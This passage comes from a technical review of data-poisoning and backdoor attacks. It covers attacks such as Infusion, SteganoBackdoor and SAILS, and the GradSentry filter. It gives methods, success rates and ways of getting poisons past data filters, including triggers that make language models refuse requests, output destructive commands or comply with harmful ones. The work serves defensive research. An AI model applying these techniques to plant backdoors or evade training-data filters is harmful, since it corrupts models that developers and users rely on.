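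The optimisation also did not favour readable text, because its objective rewarded only matching gradients. An attacker could probably add the filter as a constraint, as Koh and colleagues did with linear classifiers, though this would make the poison somewhat less effective. The result is therefore weak evidence about poisons designed to read naturally.

### Editing documents that are already there

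An attacker could keep most of the text natural by starting from real documents and changing only a few words. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Infusion* with influence functions, using Koh and Liang's formula for the effect of altering a training example. To make the calculation feasible, they approximated the Hessian one layer at a time. Their attack estimates which training examples most affect the behaviour the attacker wants, then changes those examples in the direction the formula predicts will help most.

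The first tests used images, which can be changed by small amounts. A small network was trained for ten epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each combination of target image and class (ten classes in all), the attack altered 100 training images, or 0.2% of the data, and only the last epoch was repeated with the altered images in place. The probability that the network gave the attacker's chosen class rose in all 2,000 experiments, by an average of 23 percentage points. That class became the network's top prediction in 37% of cases, up from 10% before the attack.

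The starting figure is 10% because each image was paired with all ten classes, one of which was always the network's existing prediction. In the other 1,800 cases the attack had to change the prediction, and it succeeded in 547 of them, or 30%.

Rosser and colleagues describe Infusion as competitive with inserting the target image directly under the wrong label. Across 50 experiments per method, Infusion did much better than inserting one mislabelled copy and sometimes matched inserting 100, but 100 copies worked better overall. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Choosing the most influential images worked much better than choosing images at random.

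The 37% figure is hard to compare with results for Witches' Brew because it comes from a short retraining, while the victims in Witches' Brew trained from scratch. The formula predicts the effect of a small change near the end of training. The effect shrank when the network repeated more of its training with the altered pictures, and shrank further when it trained from scratch. A real victim would normally train on the altered data from the start.

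#### Transfer between networks

Rosser and colleagues also tested whether images altered for one kind of network would affect another. They used the small residual network from the main experiment and a simpler convolutional network, with three images for each of 100 pairs of classes. Transfer was weak in both directions, though stronger from the simple network to the residual one. For some pairs, the probability of the attacker's class rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, close to the effect on the original network. These figures come from the best of the three images for each pair, so a typical attempt did worse, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network could succeed only occasionally.

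#### Ciphers and children's stories

The results on language were much weaker. One experiment used a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to encrypt text with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The attacker wanted the model to shift letters by a different number from the one in the prompt, and altered 100 of the 30,000 training examples. The attack added its changes directly to the embeddings, which Rosser and colleagues acknowledge would be impossible for someone who can only supply text. The experiment therefore tests the best the method could do without the problem of discrete tokens.

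Even so, the attack failed when the model was confident in the correct shift. In one example, the attacker's target shift gained more probability than any other wrong shift, but the model still gave the correct shift a much higher probability. The attack worked better where the model already had some tendency to confuse two shifts. With a 26-letter alphabet, shifts that differed by an even number were easier to confuse than those that differed by an odd number. With 29 letters, a prime number, fewer shifts were easy to confuse. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly strengthens behaviour the model has already learned.

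The other experiment used real tokens. The language model had about 8 million parameters and was trained on 2.1 million simple children's stories. The attacker tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". The attack used a continuous relaxation to edit 100 stories, changing about 19 tokens in each, or roughly a tenth of the text. The model then repeated the last 1,000 steps of its training.

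The probability of the chosen animal usually rose, and on average it rose more than the probabilities of eight other animals, so the effect was specific. But it was tiny, with the attacker's word overtaking the correct one in about 0.1% of the places where the model should have predicted the original animal. The attack had become harder in several ways, because the model was larger, the edited stories were a smaller share of the data, the influence estimates were less accurate, and the attack had to produce real tokens. The experiment does not show how much each of these contributed to the weak result, although the cipher results suggest that discrete tokens are not the only problem.

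Rosser and colleagues argue that such edits may escape content filters because the edits need not mention the behaviour the attacker wants, but they did not run any filters on the edited stories. Changing a tenth of the words could easily make a story less fluent, so a perplexity filter might catch it even though it resembles the original.

### Hiding a name in ordinary sentences

Other attacks target fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a pretrained model to a particular task with a much smaller dataset. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used gradients to learn the trigger itself for such attacks, much as Narcissus does for images. The poisons contain the trigger, so a filter can search for it.

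SteganoBackdoor instead starts with a trigger that people might use in real life, such as the name of a person or organisation, and removes it from the poisons. Suppose the attacker wants a model that judges film reviews to call any review positive if it mentions a certain name. The attack begins with a negative sentence that contains the name and carries the label "positive". It then replaces the tokens one at a time by gradient-guided substitution until the name is gone. Three quantities guide the choice of replacements:

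- **Strength.** The attacker takes one large training step on the poison and measures how far the loss falls on other sentences that contain the name. This is unrolling, as in MetaPoison, but with a single step.
- **Fluency.** A penalty applies once the perplexity of the sentence goes above a limit based on clean text.
- **Overlap.** Another penalty applies if any token's embedding is too similar to those of the name.

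The surrogate has already trained on sentences that openly contain the name, so it has learned the backdoor before the optimisation starts. The replacements only need to preserve the original sentence's effect. In the finished sentence, no single token contributes much to that effect, and the sentence itself does not activate the backdoor.

Xue and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, including BERT, RoBERTa and members of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. All the tests were classification tasks, so even the models designed to write text only had to choose a label. The experiments therefore don't show whether the attack could make a chatbot write something harmful.

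#### Results before and after filtering

The defence combined five filters. ONION deletes each word in turn and looks for a sharp improvement in fluency. STRIP works as it does for images, but mixes in other text instead of pictures. The other three look for tokens with unusually large gradients, predictions that change when the sentence structure changes, and predictions that are suspiciously stable. The defender removed any poison that at least one filter flagged, then trained a new model on what was left.

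In one set of tests, Xue and colleagues used different methods to make poisons from the same 50 sentences. In three of the comparisons, poisoning with the original sentences, which openly contained the trigger, succeeded more than 99% of the time without filtering but only 0–40% of the time with it. The method of Wallace and colleagues succeeded 55–82% of the time without filtering and 25–43% with it. SteganoBackdoor succeeded at least 95% of the time without filtering and at least 78% with it.

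In another set of tests, they increased the number of poisons in steps of ten until the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and then applied the filters. The results for RoBERTa-base were:

| Task | Training examples | Poisons needed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67,349 | 80 | 85.1% |
| Offensive posts | 13,240 | 60 | 87.3% |
| News topics | 120,000 | 780 | 92.3% |

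The best of five rival attacks needed 160 poisons for the film reviews, 70 for the offensive posts and 1,490 for the news topics. After filtering, none of the five succeeded more than about 60% of the time. The rivals used other kinds of trigger, such as a paraphrasing style or a fixed question, so part of the difference may come from the triggers rather than from how the attacker made the poisons.

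As with the linear classifiers, getting past the filters depended on building them into the optimisation, here through penalties for low fluency and overlap. In a test of four triggers with 50 poisons each, the full method left 36 to 45 poisons per trigger after filtering. Without the overlap penalty and the restrictions on replacement words, only 3 to 13 survived, and some triggers worked less than 20% of the time.

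#### How hard the filters were to pass

Xue and colleagues made the defender's job easier by giving four of the filters access to the actual poisoned model and letting the defender keep every clean example, even those a filter had flagged. Yet the filters removed only 5 to 14 of the 50 poisons. Four of the filters use thresholds that each flag about 5% of clean examples, so together they would flag up to 20% of clean sentences, or ten out of 50. The filters were therefore hardly more likely to flag these poisons than clean sentences.

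One reason is that most of the filters were poorly suited to the job. All but ONION are meant to examine a trained model or the inputs it receives, where the trigger is present. SteganoBackdoor's poisons contain no trigger, so probing the model with them reveals little. The tests did not include spectral signatures or activation clustering.

The bigger omission is a check on the labels. Xue and colleagues deliberately start with sentences that contradict the attacker's label, such as an obviously negative review marked "positive", and the optimisation isn't meant to resolve the contradiction, so these are not clean-label poisons. A person, or a model trained on trusted reviews, might notice the wrong label without knowing anything about the trigger. Such a check would also flag some clean examples, because film reviews and offensive posts always include ambiguous cases, but it is an obvious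 test to run before concluding that filters can't stop the attack.

#### Dependence on the victim's model

Xue and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's tokenizer but not the size or parameters of its model. They report that the attack works only when the surrogate and the victim share a tokenizer. Poisons made for one Qwen model worked at least 97% of the time on a Qwen model of a different size, but less than 8% of the time on Llama.

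But poisons sometimes failed to transfer even between models with the same tokenizer. Those made for RoBERTa-base succeeded 93.5% of the time on that model but only 5.6% on RoBERTa-large, and the results for BERT-base and BERT-large were similar. Xue and colleagues attribute the transfer failures to differences between tokenizers, which explains the failures between BERT and RoBERTa but not those within each family. An attacker may need a surrogate of the same size, at least for these older models. Winter Soldier's poisons transferred between sizes and even between tokenizers, but its test counted any response token in the model's top 20 as a success.

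Poisons made without gradients can also survive filtering. Those in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) survived 11 data-level defences.

### A filter that reads gradients

Filters based on wording may miss a fluent poison, but every poison has to affect training through its gradient. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) uses this fact to filter fine-tuning data. It scores each example without comparing it with others, unlike spectral signatures or activation clustering.

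For each example, the defender calculates the gradient of the loss for the model's last layer, which converts its internal features into predictions for the next token. This gradient is a large table of numbers. A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks it into separate directions and measures the strength σ of each. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest and converts them to shares, pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ. The score is their entropy, divided by its largest possible value:

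−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

A score near 0 means one direction dominates, while a score of 1 means all 16 are equally strong. With only four directions, for example, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a score of 0.12, and four shares of 25% give 1. Zhao and colleagues expected poisons to score higher because they have to teach the model both the normal task and the response to the trigger. The defender plots the scores for the whole dataset, looks for a dip between a low group and a high group, and removes everything above the dip.

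#### Full recall, on one kind of poison

The main tests of GradSentry used the language model Llama-2-7B, four question-and-answer datasets, and four attacks. Three attacks inserted a trigger into the text, which was a rare token, a fixed sentence, or several words in different places. The fourth rewrote the whole input in the style of the Bible. With 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and the model trained on the remaining examples never gave the attacker's response.

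GradSentry also found every poison when poisons made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. Two rival filters that sort examples into groups did badly when poisons were in the majority, as one would expect of methods that treat the smaller group as suspicious. On WebQA, one of the four datasets, more than 40% of the examples GradSentry removed were clean, compared with about 5% or less on the other three. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on data without poisons, it removed about 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the others.

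None of the poisons was optimised. All four attacks also added the same short message with a malicious link to the end of the answer, which made every poisoned answer longer, and this may explain much of the filter's success. The gradient for the last layer is a sum with one term for each token in the text being predicted, and each term adds at most one direction. If training counts only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, the gradient for a three-token answer has at most three directions, and its score can't exceed log 3 / log 16, or 0.40. A score above 0.75 requires at least nine tokens. The best thresholds for most of the datasets were close to 0.75, and many correct answers to factual questions are just a name or a date, which can be too short to score that high.

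GradSentry may therefore be partly measuring answer length. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this. Testing it on short poisoned answers, such as a single wrong name, that match the clean ones in length would show how much of the effect remains. So would testing it on a dataset whose clean answers are several paragraphs long.

#### The adaptive attack

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works. To try to make the gradient look more normal, this attacker adds some ordinary sentences to the question and puts the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious message. GradSentry again found every poison on all four datasets. Without the filter, the attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time in seven of the eight tests, so the changes had not ruined the poisons.

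The attacker made these changes by hand, though, and kept the message that probably gives the poisons away. A stronger attacker would optimise the text to keep the filter's score low while still planting the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues write out this optimisation problem but leave it for future work, and their conclusion about robustness covers only the attack they tested. They expect the stronger attack to be difficult, because the attacker would have to differentiate through the gradient and its decomposition and then find real tokens.

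Nobody has reported how GradSentry performs against SteganoBackdoor or Winter Soldier, whose poisons are quite different from those it has been tested on. SteganoBackdoor's poisons were paired with labels of about one word, which leaves little room for GradSentry's score to rise. Winter Soldier's are long pretraining passages with no question or answer, and Zhao and colleagues say using their filter on pretraining data needs further study.

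## Studies of choosing which examples to poison

Most of the attacks so far use optimisation to decide what a poison contains. An attacker can also keep the trigger and the unwanted response fixed, and use optimisation only to choose which training examples will carry them. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) separates building the poisons from selecting them, and describes selection as underexplored. Most backdoor attacks choose examples at random, according to *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023), although some poisons contribute much more to the backdoor than others.

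Selection belongs in the backdoor row of the table of attack types, between BadNets and Sleeper Agent. Each poisoned example still uses a fixed trigger, but the attacker has optimised which examples to poison. Some attacks, including Sleeper Agent and the Infusion attack of Rosser and colleagues, optimise both the choice of examples and their content. For text, selection alone has a practical advantage over editing because the attacker never has to turn a gradient into real tokens.

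### Swapping labels in preference data

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons, in which annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these comparisons by raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) attacked DPO using a dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Their attacker adds a trigger to the end of some prompts and swaps the labels on the two responses, so that the model learns to prefer harmful responses when the trigger is present.

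To choose the comparisons, the attacker first trains a model on the clean data and calculates a margin for each comparison:

m = β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))].

Here a is the better response and b the worse one, π and π₀ are the probabilities the model gives them after and before DPO, and β is a constant. During training, each comparison's effect on the parameters is weighted by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is small if the model already strongly prefers the better response. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of m. A comparison with m = 3 has a weight of 0.05 with its correct labels and 0.95 with the labels swapped, so the attacker swaps the labels on the comparisons with the largest m.

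GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' responses from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data:

| Share of data poisoned | Random selection | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough, compared with 3–4% in earlier work. The earlier figure comes from PPO, a different training method that first trains a separate model to score responses. But their own results support a similar reduction, because 0.5% selected by margin did as much harm as 4% selected at random. On their other measure, the rating from a separately trained reward model, 1% selected by margin was needed to match the random 4%. The reduction is therefore roughly fourfold to eightfold, though the random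 results are noisy enough for 5% poison to look less harmful than 4%.

The margin comes from the formula for the DPO gradient, but calculating it requires only the model's probabilities. The selection method that did calculate gradients picked the comparisons whose gradients extended furthest in the direction of the data's average gradient. It worked better than random selection but not as well as the margin, and combining the two could give worse results than the margin alone. On Mistral 7B, taking the 1% of comparisons with the largest margins gave a score of 4.57 on the reward model's measure of harm, while taking the top 5% by margin and narrowing them to 1% by gradient gave 2.82. This is weak evidence against gradient matching, because the average gradient of the training data is not the gradient of the attacker's goal.

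Spreading the poisons over different topics did not help either. The best comparisons to poison also depended on the model. The top 0.5% for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 7B barely overlapped with either. Without a trigger, selection still halved the share of the data that had to be poisoned, from 50% to 25%, but few attackers could control that much.

Selecting poisons by margin made them easier to catch with one kind of filter. With 5% of the data poisoned, removing the 10% of examples with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisons selected by margin but missed most of those selected at random or by gradient, probably because the poisoned model had learned the high-margin poisons especially well. Removing the examples with the highest loss, the more usual precaution, missed most poisons of every kind. Spectral signatures did not separate the poisons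 from clean data, and clustering the last-layer gradients, an approach related to EPIC, isolated too few of them to be useful. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran these tests with ten times as much poison as their most efficient attack needs.

### The same number of poisons, from 3% to 80% success

Muhamed and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples to poison affects attack success when the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisons stay the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with three backdoors, which made it refuse harmless requests, output a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples from the same pool carried the trigger.

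Testing every possible set of poisons to find the best one is impractical. In the small version of the refusal test, the attacker chooses four poisons from a pool of 900, which allows about 27 billion sets. Training and testing a model on one set takes about three minutes, so testing them all on one processor would take some 150,000 years.

Their method, SAILS, replaces most of these trials with predictions. The attacker first trains models on a few hundred random sets and measures how well each set plants the backdoor. A small language model then learns to predict this result from the text of the whole set. The attacker uses it to score hundreds of thousands of new sets, runs real trials on a few of the most promising, adds the results to the small model's training data and repeats. The attacker chooses the final set by its result in a real trial, not by its predicted score. The attacker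 never needs the victim model's gradients.

The main rival was TRAK, a gradient-based approximation to influence functions, in a version that also compares the model's internal representations of the examples. Trials in this table are complete training runs:

| Selection method | Trials | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
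| TRAK with representations | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| TRAK with representations | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Muhamed and colleagues report that SAILS beats the strongest influence methods by 30 percentage points on average. They compared SAILS with the best influence method for each backdoor, but gave SAILS 1,500 trials and the influence method only ten. When SAILS and TRAK each had 1,500 trials, SAILS led by 21 points, and TRAK did no better on average than trying 1,500 random sets and keeping the best.

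SAILS still performed best when the victim trained for longer on about 900 to 1,000 clean examples and five or nine poisons. A scorer trained on the small runs, followed by about ten full-size trials, found sets that succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 28% for an average random set. The best of 120 random sets, which took about the same total computation to find, averaged 52%.

These experiments probably show close to the widest gap between good and bad sets, because Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest number of poisons that had any noticeable effect. In the full-size tests, gradient-selected sets of up to four poisons never worked, but success rose sharply with larger sets. With many more poisons than the minimum, even a random set would probably work well, so selection would add little. In the main experiments, the attacker could also run trials with the victim's own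 clean data, which a real attacker may not have.

The result also depends on the training method. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and trained on all the examples at once, the selected sets stopped working entirely. With ordinary training in small batches, the same sets still succeeded up to 71% of the time in individual runs, so developers can't rely on extra clean data to stop a small number of well-chosen poisons.

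### Why ranking examples one at a time fails

Influence methods usually score each example and select those with the highest scores, which can go wrong because the scores are inaccurate. Muhamed and colleagues checked TRAK by training a separate model with each candidate as the only poison. The rank correlation between TRAK's scores and the actual effects (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones) was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for harmful compliance. TRAK did not identify the best single poison for any of the three backdoors. It calculates gradients at one setting of the parameters, whereas the victim's parameters keep changing over dozens of passes through the data.

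Perfect scores would not solve the problem, because the effects of poisons don't simply add up. Suppose an attacker can use two of three poisons to plant a refusal backdoor, and tests each possible choice on 100 triggered questions:

| Poisons | Refusals if effects added up | Actual refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 |
| B | 28 | 28 |
| C | 15 | 15 |
| A and B | 58 | 33 |
| A and C | 45 | 60 |

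Ranking selects A and B, the two best individual poisons. But both are questions about planets and teach the model nearly the same thing, so B is largely redundant and adds only three refusals to A's 30. C is a question about cooking, and it complements A. Together, A and C teach the model that the trigger matters whatever the topic, so it refuses questions that neither poison would have affected alone. Ranking would fail here even without this complementarity, because A and C would still produce 45 refusals if their effects simply added up, compared with 33 for A and B.

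In general, the success of a set S can be written as

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …,

where aᵢ is the separate effect of example i, bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together, and the remaining terms cover larger groups. In the example, b is −25 for A and B and +15 for A and C. Ranking uses only the aᵢ. Muhamed and colleagues proved that if the other terms are large enough, the top-ranked set can fall short of the best one by any amount, even when every aᵢ is exact. (The proof uses a measure of success with no upper limit, while a real success rate cannot exceed 100%.)

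Their experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the refusal test, the four poisons that worked best individually succeeded 49% of the time when used together. A greedy search, which built the set by repeatedly adding the poison that most improved it, raised the success rate to 76% but took about 3,600 trials. Two poisons chosen this way never triggered a refusal, and three did so 33% of the time. Four copies of the single best poison had no effect.

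An attacker can reduce redundancy by penalising examples that resemble those already chosen. In the full-size refusal test, TRAK alone succeeded only 3–6% of the time, but with the best penalty it reached 76%, close to the 80% for SAILS. For the command backdoor, the best result was 49%, against 69% for SAILS. Redundancy seems to explain most of TRAK's failure in the refusal test but not for the command backdoor. Pathmanathan and colleagues may have seen no benefit from choosing more varied poisons because a set of several hundred is already fairly varied.

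Searching more candidates for a high score can make the attack worse. On a smaller model, expanding the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates raised TRAK's scores but lowered attack success from 36% to 16%. With more candidates, the search finds more examples whose scores are much too high. SAILS improved from 60% to 68% with the larger pool, probably because its real trials reveal these scoring errors.

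Scoring whole sets is not enough either. When Muhamed and colleagues used gradient matching to select whole sets, it reached 47% to 53% for the command backdoor and was not among the top ten methods for the other two. A version of Gradient Cancelling averaged 4% in the full-size tests, far below an average random set. Both methods were designed to guide changes to a poison's content, and choosing among finished examples leaves far fewer ways to produce the required gradient.

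### Reweighting and rewriting

Influence scores may identify useful examples even when they predict the effects of training poorly. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour they studied was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select either the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most or the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most.

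First they either doubled the weight of the selected examples or deleted them, which is the kind of change influence functions are meant to predict. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were often no larger than those of reweighting random examples.

They then kept the selected prompts and rewrote the responses. When the new responses declined to answer, the models declined 7 to 21 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than before. Rewriting the same number of random examples added 0 to 6 points. Rewriting the responses to attempt an answer made the models decline less often.

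The difference makes sense because an influence score describes the effect of an example's original response. Rewriting the response produces a new gradient that may point in a very different direction. Luo and colleagues found that examples predicted to discourage the behaviour were predicted to encourage it after rewriting. Examples whose responses already decline to answer leave less room for such a change, however relevant they are.

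On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues compared influence functions with several other ways of selecting examples to rewrite, including TRAK, gradient size and loss. Influence functions produced the largest lasting effect, while most of the others did little better than random selection. The advantage was less consistent when the goal was to weaken safety training. Rewriting examples to comply with harmful requests lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's safety score on HarmBench from 0.84 to 0.42 when influence functions picked the examples most supportive of refusal, and to 0.63 when the examples were chosen at random. On another test, which uses prompts written to get around safety training, random examples did slightly more damage.

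Luo and colleagues rewrite examples by replacing the response and keeping the prompt, and Muhamed and colleagues make their poisons the same way. Luo and colleagues were not studying backdoors, however, and their rewritten examples contain no trigger. An example may have little effect in its original form but a large effect once an attacker rewrites it, so deleting or repeating examples is a poor way to judge which ones an attacker could use.

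### Consequences for testing models and defences

Testing only a few random sets of poisons can lead an evaluator to badly underestimate the risk. In the small refusal test, 82% of random sets never made the model refuse, so an evaluator who tried three sets would have about a 55% chance of seeing no effect. They might conclude that four poisons are harmless, although a well-chosen set of four succeeds 72% of the time. For the same reason, minimum poison counts measured with random examples are only upper limits on the number a careful attacker needs.

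Such an attacker is plausible, since Muhamed and colleagues estimate that the search for one small test takes 76 hours on a single processor and costs $75 to $150. Evaluators should therefore report how many sets they tried and the best result as well as the average. Trying many random sets is a useful check even without a learned scorer, because it matched the best gradient-based ranking with the same amount of compute.

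Selection also complicates comparisons between optimised and fixed-trigger attacks. Part of Sleeper Agent's success, for example, comes from its choice of images. If a study uses carefully chosen examples for the optimised attack and random ones for the fixed trigger, that may explain part of the difference in results. A fair comparison would use carefully chosen examples for both.

Muhamed and colleagues did not run any filters on their selected sets, and SAILS is not designed to avoid detection. All their poisons for a given backdoor share a trigger and a response, which a developer might notice, but there are so few of them that a filter looking for an unusual group has little to detect. Filter tests on other selected poisons gave mixed results. The low-loss filter caught most of the preference poisons selected by margin, but in tests by Han and colleagues, activation clustering caught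 almost none of the carefully chosen pictures with fixed image triggers.

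## Tests on unknown models, commercial services and published data

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker knew the layout of the victim's network, had its training data and could alter whichever examples they liked. An outsider attacking a company's model would usually have none of these advantages. Optimised poisons lose much of their effect when the victim's network differs from the surrogate, although an attacker can recover some of it by using several kinds of surrogate. Hand-made poisons don't depend on a surrogate and may be enough where nobody filters the data.

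### Retesting attacks under equal conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared attacks whose developers had tested them in very different ways. They first repeated four of the attacks under roughly the original conditions, with 100 trials each, and then changed one condition at a time.

| Change to the original test | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Turner and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
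|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Common training method with augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as surrogate and victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| ε = 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Victim's network differs from the surrogate | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

The original results held up, but most depended on conditions that a real victim might not reproduce. Augmentation weakened all four attacks. For Convex Polytope, the main text of the paper gives 19% in the augmentation test, while its appendix gives 12%. Convex Polytope tolerated a tighter perturbation bound but mostly failed on an unfamiliar network. Turner's attack did no worse on an unfamiliar network because its original version already used a different network as the surrogate.

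The last row matters for attacks on physical objects because a luggage scanner will rarely scan a bag from exactly the angle in the attacker's photograph. Mirroring the picture alone defeated most feature-collision attacks.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the share of poison at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while Turner's attack rose from 6% to 92%. Two attacks tested at the same percentage are therefore not comparable if their datasets differ in size.

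The benchmark used ε = 8 and randomly chosen targets and classes, and allowed 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. The attacker computed the poisons on a ResNet-18, and the victims trained three kinds of network from scratch. The four attacks had average success rates between 0.67% and 2.67%. The rates were low partly because the attacks were used outside their intended setting, since three of them were designed for pretrained networks and the limit on pixel changes also applied to the patch in Turner's poisons. Still, the results show that the attacks' high published success rates are a poor guide to how well they work against a victim who trains from scratch.

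Attacks on pretrained networks worked mainly when the attacker had the same network as the victim. In that part of the benchmark, the victim kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had computed the poisons on the victim's network, and 8.5% of the time otherwise. On TinyImageNet, the rates were 100% and 10.5%. The higher rates are still relevant because many developers build on a few popular public networks, but an attacker has to guess which one the victim uses.

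### Transfer from one network to another

Gradient matching did much better than the four older attacks when the victim trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues ran Witches' Brew on the same benchmark with different sets of surrogates:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 30% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
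| Two of each network | 49% | 38% | 35% | 41% |

The 45% success rate on a familiar network is half the rate in the attack's own main tests, which allowed perturbations twice as large. Schwarzschild and colleagues list 25% for MobileNetV2 instead of 36%, but the two groups' figures match for the other two networks. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 transferred fairly well to MobileNetV2, perhaps because both designs have shortcuts that let information skip layers. The attack mostly failed on VGG11, which has no such shortcuts.

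Using four copies of ResNet-18 as surrogates did not help against VGG11, while adding two VGG11 networks raised success from 8% to 35%. The mixed ensemble worked because it included the victim's design. An attacker can reasonably try this, since a handful of designs are very common, but the 35% does not apply to a design the attacker has left out.

Souri and colleagues tested that harder case with Sleeper Agent, using 500 poisons and ε = 16:

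| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | not tested | 29% | 32% | 30% |
| MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 | 70% | not tested | 46% | 58% |
| The two designs other than the victim's | 63% | 42% | 55% | 54% |
| All three designs | 68% | 67% | 85% | 73% |

An ensemble that excluded the victim's design averaged 53.6%, compared with 29.9% for a single surrogate. The backdoor carries over to unfamiliar networks, but less reliably than to familiar ones. Success also depends on the surrogate chosen. Poisons made with VGG11 alone worked on 57% of triggered images when the victim used ResNet-18, while poisons made with ResNet-18 worked on only 32% when the victim used VGG11. The 70% in the second row is probably partly due to ResNet-34, which is a deeper version of the victim's network.

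Sleeper Agent's results look better than those for Witches' Brew partly because its poisons could change each pixel by twice as much. Under the benchmark's tighter limit, Sleeper Agent was much weaker even on a known network, so it would probably succeed even less often on an unknown one.

In both sets of tests, the attacker trained the surrogates on CIFAR-10, as the victim did, so only the victim's network was unfamiliar. A real attacker would often have to guess the training data too, and Bullseye Polytope did worse when the surrogates and the victim's network shared no training images. Optimised text can be just as sensitive to the victim's model, as SteganoBackdoor's failures within a single model family showed.

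### A test on Google's AutoML

Geiping and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew on a commercial service, Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the network it uses. They computed the poisons on a ResNet-18, uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet and ran the training five times. The model ranked the attacker's label among its five most likely labels for the target in all five runs, and ranked it first in one.

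The attack succeeded in one of five runs by the usual standard, which counts only the top label. All five runs used the same target and poisons, so they show how much the result varies between training runs but not how often the attack would work on other targets. The perturbation bound was ε = 32, four times the benchmark's limit and large enough that a careful observer might notice the changes.

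The attacker also had a great deal of control, because the budget of 0.1% of ImageNet amounts to nearly every picture in one class. The test is good evidence that poisons made with a public network can influence an unknown commercial system, but an outsider could hardly have run it in this form.

### How an outsider could get data into a training set

Posting pictures online gives an attacker little control over what a developer collects. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. In a dataset with a thousand equal classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the images, a fifth of the smallest share that Geiping and colleagues used on ImageNet.

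Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two better methods. One exploits the fact that many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original websites, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses.

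Carlini and colleagues calculated that buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost no more than $60 a year. To check that people still download such datasets, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

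The buyer of a domain controls the picture but not its caption, much like an attacker who can't change labels. The attack still doesn't need clean-label poisons, because nobody checks by hand whether 400 million pictures match their captions. The attacker can look for captions that mention the desired label and replace the pictures entirely. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by training an image-and-text model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, changed the classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, they made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

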